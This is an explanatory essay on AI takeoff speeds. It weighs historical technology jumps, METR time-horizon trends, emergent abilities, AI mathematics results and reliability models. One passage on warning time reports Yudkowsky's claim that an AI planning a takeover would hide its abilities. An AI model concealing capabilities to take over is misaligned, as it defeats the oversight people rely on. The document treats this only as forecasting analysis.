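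*Hard Takeoff* also describes how an AI might get more hardware without any new insight. A slowly improving AI calculates that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it uses the extra power so inefficiently that it works only ten times faster, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and each improvement will now benefit a much larger system.

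AI Impacts has a good answer to part of the argument for a jump. If extra hardware brings such large gains, developers will notice, and they will already be using enormous amounts of it when AI approaches human level. AI companies spend billions on training, which supports this. But all those computers could also run a new algorithm, so the more hardware is in place when the algorithm is discovered, the larger its effect. The argument for a jump then depends on whether one discovery could still make a very large difference, and we can't tell that from the amount of hardware alone.

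### Is evolution a good guide?

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. An AI developer who keeps making systems larger might similarly get many modest improvements, and then one that changes everything.

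The essay offers a rough timescale, which it describes as very forced. Humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, and complex animals have existed for about 500 million years. If AI's history since 1955 followed the same proportions, only about a year would separate chimpanzee-level AI from human-level AI. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic test.

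In 2008 Yudkowsky put less weight on the example. He wrote that it "lightly suggests" a threshold, at which evolution adds the last part and a mind becomes far more powerful. But he acknowledged that millions of years were long enough for many complex changes, so the difference might have built up gradually. Some of it might also come from motivation, if early humans were more curious. *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", lists among the paper's questions how much of the gap comes from humans being individually smarter. AI Impacts suspects that much of it comes from groups, since language lets people share what they learn.

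Christiano's main reply was that evolution selected for leaving more descendants, not for skill in science or engineering. Being slightly better at designing technology does little to help a chimpanzee reproduce, so small changes might have made chimpanzees much better at it without being favoured by selection. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally adds one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers want useful systems, so they should find such improvements early and make them gradually.

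*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes two further reasons from Christiano. Evolution cannot look ahead to the skills that distant descendants will need. It also acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on knowledge, although the group benefits enormously. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) adds that nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime disappears when it dies. Humans escaped this huge waste once they could hand down much of what they knew. AI developers have no equivalent waste to end, because they can save and copy a trained system.

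This reply does not depend on engineers being cleverer than evolution. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out that even clumsy developers would make steady progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. Greater understanding might even bring more jumps, because it can lead to more fundamental insights.

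Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when people deliberately aim for general ability. But he argued that early humans succeeded by chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and that the brains that did this turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants. He saw no reason to be confident that an AI with most of that generality would come first and have a modest effect.

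Christiano has the stronger argument, because the human case looks much less like a general law about intelligence once one considers what evolution was selecting for. However, he predicts smooth progress only in abilities developers are trying to improve. He said that the features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. If some dangerous ability is a by-product of the ones companies sell, it could still appear suddenly.

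### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts' historical study helps check some of these claims. Its researchers gathered possible examples of sudden progress from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered rewards. For each example they chose something measurable, collected historical figures and looked for jumps. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production, particle accelerators and treatments for syphilis.

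Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a jump of at least a hundred years. In 12 trends, or 32%, a hundred-year jump was also robust, a clear break with the earlier trend. Ten events caused these robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first working telegraph cable across the Atlantic
- the second cable, eight years later
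- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- the high-temperature superconductor of 1987

Thresholds explain several of the jumps, including the one in transatlantic travel time. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. When rockets gained enough range in 1957, the travel time from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace notes that anyone following rocket speeds could have seen this jump coming. People may therefore be able to predict a sudden change in one measure well in advance by following another.

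Jumps were also more common in features that were not a product's main purpose. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The owners of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. This pattern supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother where people are directly trying to achieve it.

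Nuclear weapons provide evidence for both sides. They released so much energy for their weight that they represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. By the time scientists understood that such bombs were possible, a huge project to build them was already worthwhile, which is the kind of late discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars developing them. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first ones produced explosions more cheaply than earlier explosives did, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

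An invention can also be very important without causing a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend for American syphilis deaths, which were already falling quickly. Jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. If that relationship is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

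### What base rate does this support?

On average, each trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in a given trend over the next twenty years is about 2%. Across ten unrelated trends, the chance of at least one over the same period is about 18%. By this base rate, a large jump in any particular measure of AI is unlikely, but a jump in at least one of several measures would be less surprising.

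Even these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps. It calls its result a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate check of 50 technologies, which found "big" jumps in 12. Its author guesses that a third of these, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and suspects that this is still too many.

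Other biases make jumps look rarer than they are. The researchers studied some trends only for limited periods, so they may have missed jumps. Most of the jumps they found came after 1800, perhaps because older records are poor, and including centuries with sparse data lowers the average rate of jumps. The study gives no direct estimate of how often jumps equal to a few years' progress occur, although these could matter a great deal in AI.

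Past technologies may be the wrong comparison for advanced AI, because none of them could do research. Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains* makes fun of relying on the past. Its sceptic has only ever seen evolution at work, and refuses to believe that brains could design a complicated machine in as little as a decade. Hanson accepted that the debate depended on whether the comparison holds. In *How Different AGI Software*, he wrote that the argument for foom requires the software behind the first AGI to differ from the usual pattern of innovation in products and software, and he saw no good reason to expect that.

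AI Impacts similarly found no persuasive argument that a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies, although it called the question open. At the time, it had verified only about five historical jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the larger study, Grace said that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The record therefore supports steps as a starting assumption, but jumps are not rare enough to ignore.

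### How much warning would there be?

Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky all expected very fast change eventually. Hanson guessed that an economy of human-level machines would double every week to every month, compared with about every sixteen years for the world economy in 2008. Christiano expects AI that develops better AI to lead to runaway growth, and he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

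Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree, mostly about what people will see beforehand. Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy first, giving people plenty of warning. Yudkowsky doubts that steady technical progress would be so visible. He thinks regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads until after a much more capable AI had destroyed the world, and that an AI planning to take over would have good reason to hide its abilities.

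What people should do now depends on who is right. If change comes gradually, no single group will control it, and it makes sense to strengthen governments' and companies' ability to respond. If it comes suddenly, researchers will need methods for controlling AI ready in advance, without having tested them on anything comparable, and much will depend on who builds the first such system. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson granted that if a local explosion might happen soon, it would make more sense for everybody, not just AI developers, to worry about control today.

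## Has measured AI progress come in steps or in jumps?

Past technologies make steps a reasonable starting assumption, but AI now has its own record to check. Most older tests can't settle the question because they give a percentage of correct answers, which has to level off near 100 however fast the systems are improving. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a scale with no upper limit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Their scale, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

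### How METR measures time horizons

METR first hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. According to the news site The Decoder, training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) takes people about 45 minutes, and training an image model that can withstand attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

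The AI then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a person needs time t for a task, the AI's chance of completing it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter.

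A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that are hard to score. The people METR times also start with no background, like new employees. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

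### A faster trend, but no clear jump

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling times, in days, were:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
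| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Progress sped up in both versions. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, puts growth at about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before. It adds that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many different tests into one score, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Two separately built measures therefore sped up at about the same time, and both changes can be explained without a single model far above the trend.

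The exact pace depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR revised its tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. These changes alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take.

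Many people saw Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as a leap because of its strong hacking skills. In May 2026 METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released about four and a half months before Mythos, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. At the pace measured since 2024, the best model should have reached about 15½ hours by Mythos's release, so 16 hours is almost exactly on trend.

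However, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. The range from 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the pace since 2024 and nearly a year at the slower pace since 2023. This uncertainty could hide a jump of several months' progress, but not one of ten years, the smallest that AI Impacts calls "moderate".

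On Anthropic's own capability index, however, Mythos was ahead of trend. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it represented about six months of progress in only two, which is a discontinuity of four months. On a version of the index converted to Epoch's scale, Mythos was about on trend. Todd suggests that Anthropic's index contains more tests of coding and of long independent work, though a reader replied that both charts used the same underlying data.

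Todd considers four possible explanations for the apparent jump. The first is chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The second is that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute, which would bring some future progress forward without changing the long-run pace. The third is that AI learned general skills for long tasks, so that further doublings become easier. The fourth is that AI is already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. This last explanation gained support when METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Todd thought the first two explanations most plausible for Mythos.

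The third explanation would matter most for the future. An AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might need little extra skill to keep going for several months, so the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. One of Todd's readers objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week task isn't necessarily ready to guide a project of a million lines of code. The objection is reasonable, because longer projects often require different skills. Kwa and colleagues' data fitted an exponential much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity, but the pace has quickened since 2024, and the record so far is consistent with either view.

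### What newer models did

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model forecast transformative AI from compute, also forecast METR's trend. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low guess of 15 hours and a high guess of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described these forecasts as much too conservative. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

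METR had too few long tasks, so it built more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which was Cotra's high guess.

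The update also covers work that a computer cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train a model on mathematics and programming by automatically rewarding correct answers over millions of attempts, but they have no equally quick way to reward a good choice of research topic. The steady trend therefore describes work with checkable answers, and other abilities may be improving at a different pace.

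In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Some gap was to be expected, because METR had long warned that its tasks were tidier than real work. The slower growth is the more serious finding, though it covers only four months at one company.

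### The plateau that did not arrive

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani offered a competing reading of METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. The best models released around that date had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours, which implies a ceiling twice as high, about three or four hours.

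The S-curve fitted the past data very well, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They had chosen their curve to minimise that error, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models with horizons of seconds or minutes as much influence as recent ones.

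They also made an argument that resembles the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis over successive S-curves. Their second model treats an AI's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and "reasoning", each with its own S-curve. For reasoning, developers train the model to work through a problem at length before answering. They dated the midpoint for basic models to 21 November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning to 6 June 2026. The second model's forecasts were nearly the same as those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

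A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose that k technologies each grow at the same rate before levelling off one after another. Their product at first grows k times as fast as any one of them, then k − 1 times as fast once the first levels off, and so on until it stops growing. Growth in this simplified version slows in stages, but METR's doubling times had been getting shorter. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this mismatch by letting reasoning improve faster than basic models did.

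Later models have far exceeded the simple S-curve's ceiling of three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, reached 289 minutes on METR's original tasks before the paper appeared. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, Mythos Preview at least 16 and GPT-6 Astra about 40. Any one of these measurements could be wrong by a large factor, but that ceiling cannot explain all of them. The two-part model fit the data for longer, but METR's November update showed no levelling-off after July.

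Ge and colleagues called the plateau a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and they said that another breakthrough could postpone it. They were also right that a good exponential fit does not show that growth will continue. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting S-curves itself. Until growth slows, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. *METR Time Horizons* made the milder forecast that the pace would fall back towards one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a large share of companies' compute and they could no longer expand it so quickly. That had not happened on METR's scale by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

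### Does office work improve just as steadily?

METR's tasks are mostly technical, so they can't show whether workers in other fields should expect steady change. Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies progress in computing, examined thousands of real tasks from across the American economy. They wanted to know whether AI would suddenly become able to do work at which it had recently been useless, leaving workers and governments no time to prepare. They found that progress was fast but visible in advance. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) describes AI's abilities as rising steadily instead of arriving in "crashing waves".

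In METR's formula, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles from two hours to four and then to eight. If β is 1, its chance of completing a task that takes a human four hours rises from 33% to 50% to 67%. If β is 3, the chance rises from 11% to 50% to 89%. The horizon grows at the same rate in both cases, but in the second, AI goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable on the task within two doublings, or about seven months at the pace reported in November. A smooth trend in the time horizon is therefore compatible with either a rising tide or a crashing wave, depending on β.

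The MIT finding is good evidence against AI becoming able to do most office work all at once, but weaker evidence about any particular job. An average over thousands of tasks will rise smoothly even if individual tasks go from impossible to easy at different times, and a translator or a bookkeeper may care about only a few of them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In three-digit addition, for example, versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong as their training compute grew by several factors of ten, and then accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). If abilities really appear like this,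 a developer could train a slightly larger model and find that it had gained a dangerous skill without warning.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo countered that the suddenness often came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a model can improve at every digit for a long time while its score stays near zero. When they counted the wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which was exact match.

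The arithmetic behind this applies to any task in which every step has to be right. If an AI gets each step right with probability a, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps with probability aⁿ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

n = ln(½) / ln(a), or about 0.69 / (1 − a) when mistakes are rare.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed half the time |
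|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 98% | 36% | about 34 |
| 99.5% | 78% | about 138 |

Raising single-step accuracy from 98% to 99.5% cuts the error rate to a quarter and so lets a model complete tasks four times as long. A 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues, cited by Ge and colleagues, shows how shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the time horizon doubles at the same intervals.

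Real tasks don't fit the formula as neatly. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR tested it on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. If its failures were only random slips, it should have succeeded about half the time on each task. Instead it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures must therefore come from something the model can't do at all. An AI can also notice and fix a mistake, which makes its success rate higher than the formula implies.

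Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that every sudden improvement comes from the choice of scoring rule. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on several tests, models did no better than guessing until their error at predicting text fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. A smoother score also does not always make progress less surprising in practice. Someone who needs a working program or a valid proof cares about the all-or-nothing score, because software that is 99% correct may not run and a proof with one false step is invalid.

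### Mathematics jumped by decades

No field has changed faster than mathematics. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In August 2026, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reported that OpenAI had found the ten solutions with about $2,000 worth of computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

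djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on LessWrong, measured the change. The author ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for one year was four. The average had been less than one a year, so the new rate was about 70 times as high.

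This gain equaled more than three decades of earlier progress, a "moderate" jump by AI Impacts' standard. But it came from many separate results over six months rather than one leap by one system, so the count may show a change of pace more than a single jump.

djbinder found no support for the objection that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can disprove a conjecture without much theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 21%, for the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%.

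Counts of solved problems still need careful interpretation. Volunteers keep a list of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), they changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier, but nobody had updated the list. A curator who starts searching old journals can therefore make it look as if many problems were solved at once. This error is much less likely with problems that hundreds of experts follow, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

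### How can results leap while scores creep up?

General capability scores showed no comparable leap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but it was only four points above its overall score.

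Much of the difference arises because "open" problems are the ones mathematicians haven't solved, so the list begins roughly where human ability ends. Imagine 1,000 problems of steadily increasing difficulty, of which people have solved the first 900. An AI can solve the first 800 in the first year and 50 more each year after that. Its score on the whole set rises smoothly through 800, 850, 900 and 950, but the number of open problems it has solved goes 0, 0, 0, 50. Planes followed the same pattern when their range became long enough to cross the Atlantic.

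Cheap repetition makes the change sharper. An AI that gets 90% of steps right completes a 50-step proof only once in about 200 attempts, which is useless if a person has to read them all. But suppose a program can check each proof automatically. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − 0.00515)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Attempts by the same model are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller. Even so, a model that rarely succeeds can be useful if a reliable checker identifies its correct attempts, and mathematics has such checkers. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

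AI companies can also try far more problems than mathematicians could. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and it solved or partly solved about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. Few experts would spend months on a problem with a 9% chance of success, and there are too few experts to attempt 4,000 problems at once. Some of the jump in solved problems is therefore due to more serious attempts being made.

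Meanwhile, some scores were close to their maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Even a model twice as good could gain at most two points, so the score would show almost no further progress just as AI began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

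The burst may not last at this rate, even if AI keeps improving. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that people were mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new questions, such as what some very distant digit of pi is, but very few lead to new ideas. With 32 of the top 100 problems gone in six months, the same pace would use up the rest in little more than a year. A later fall in the count could simply mean that fewer good problems were left.

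In other fields, the change in pace has depended on the kind of work. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR researchers used public records to look for changes in the pace of discovery. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though most of the famous solutions were still to come. Well-known algorithms were not clearly becoming more efficient at a faster rate. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware, as it had since 2013.

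Lack of effort can't fully explain this last result, because researchers had already used AI to set records on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. METR suggests that companies may have spent much more on finding security flaws, or that some problems suit language models better. Long-studied algorithms may also have less room left for improvement. Or AI companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, in which case the public record would miss the discoveries that matter most for the speed of AI progress.

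## Does more computing power alone make AI reliably autonomous?

An AI can prove famous theorems and still be unable to run an office for a week without supervision. Mathematicians can discard its failed proofs, but an AI acting on its own has to get most things right the first time, and keep doing so when conditions change. Forecasts based on compute usually assume that this reliability will come with ability, but the scaling laws behind them describe only how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows.

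### What scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes. Their error in predicting text fell smoothly as the researchers increased the compute, the amount of text or the number of parameters. Each relationship was a power law, meaning that multiplying the resource by a given factor always cuts the error by the same percentage. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result. For a model with N parameters that learns from D tokens (words or pieces of words), they estimated

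error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is a floor, since even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute and lowers the error to 1.81, which halves the part above the floor. With this improvement, the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%.

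Small improvements in text prediction have mattered a lot, because models that predict text slightly better have often gained new skills too. But prediction error is an average over all text, so a wrong adjective can add as much to it as a wrong command that deletes a customer's records. It is also measured under easy conditions, because the model always sees the correct text so far, whereas an agent (an AI that takes a series of actions towards a goal) has to continue from its own earlier actions, including its mistakes. Scaling laws for text don't predict how often an agent will notice that it has gone wrong.

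### Compute, data, training and tools

A model's performance depends on more than compute, as Chinchilla shows. DeepMind trained it with about the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on almost every test, and the only important change was how DeepMind divided the compute between model size and data.

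Training methods can matter even more. OpenAI used examples and ratings from people to train models to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of one such model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The larger model probably knew more, but it had learned only to continue text, and in ordinary text a request is not always followed by a helpful answer.

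More recent gains came largely from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test that allows no external tools and is less similar to reinforcement learning training. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it might have missed a change. Still, if compute alone had driven the acceleration, the gains would probably have been more even.

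Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, gives more credit to the software around the model. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that much of the advance in early 2026 probably came from code interpreters, automatic checks and "harnesses", the programs that feed a model its task and carry out its actions. METR got some evidence on harnesses when it moved its tests to a different software system. On its newer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes on the old system and 57 on the new one, and OpenAI's o3 had 116 and 119. So swapping one competent harness for another made little difference. This comparison does not test Marcus's main claim, because both systems let the models run code and METR did not measure their performance without it.

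Nobody can say exactly how much each ingredient contributed, since each makes the others more useful. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Larger models are more likely to meet that condition. Reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute, as does running a model for longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, considers longer running the main driver of recent gains, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Compute has been necessary for today's agents, but the same amount used with the methods of 2020 would not have produced them.

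### Ord's half-life

A time horizon normally describes tasks that an AI completes half the time, which is not good enough for most unsupervised work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at stricter standards. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

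p = 2^(−t/h),

and the longest task it completes with probability p is

t = h × log₂(1/p).

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives about 5 hours at 80% reliability, 2 hours 26 minutes at 90%, 14 minutes at 99%, and 83 seconds at 99.9%. Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

This pattern would arise if a task were a chain of small steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. That would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating itself. As Ord points out, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

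In the model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so it should take 6.1 doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length. Ord used METR's original doubling time of seven months and estimated a delay of about four years. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months.

### Where the model fits badly

METR has also measured 80% horizons, so this part of the model can be checked. Ord took the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from METR's paper. The GPT-5 figures come from a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

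| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

All three models do worse than the formula predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced time horizons, reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's formula predicts that they would be only about three times shorter.

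Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on if a number k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model in the data had a k below 1, mostly near 0.6. This means that agents do better than the half-life formula implies on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Since high reliability is only possible on short tasks, the correction worsens the outlook for dependable agents.

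The estimate for humans was lower still, about 0.37. People in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, they would have completed 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, an ability that an autonomous worker badly needs. However, the human figures mix people of different skill, and that alone could produce such a curve.

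The same problem affects the AI figures. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. Averaged over both groups, the success rate is 72% for one-hour tasks, 56% for two-hour tasks and 47% for three-hour tasks. Someone who read these rates as the progress of a typical task would conclude that, among attempts still running, the risk of failure falls from 28% in the first hour to 22% in the second and 16% in the third. The risk appears to fall because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

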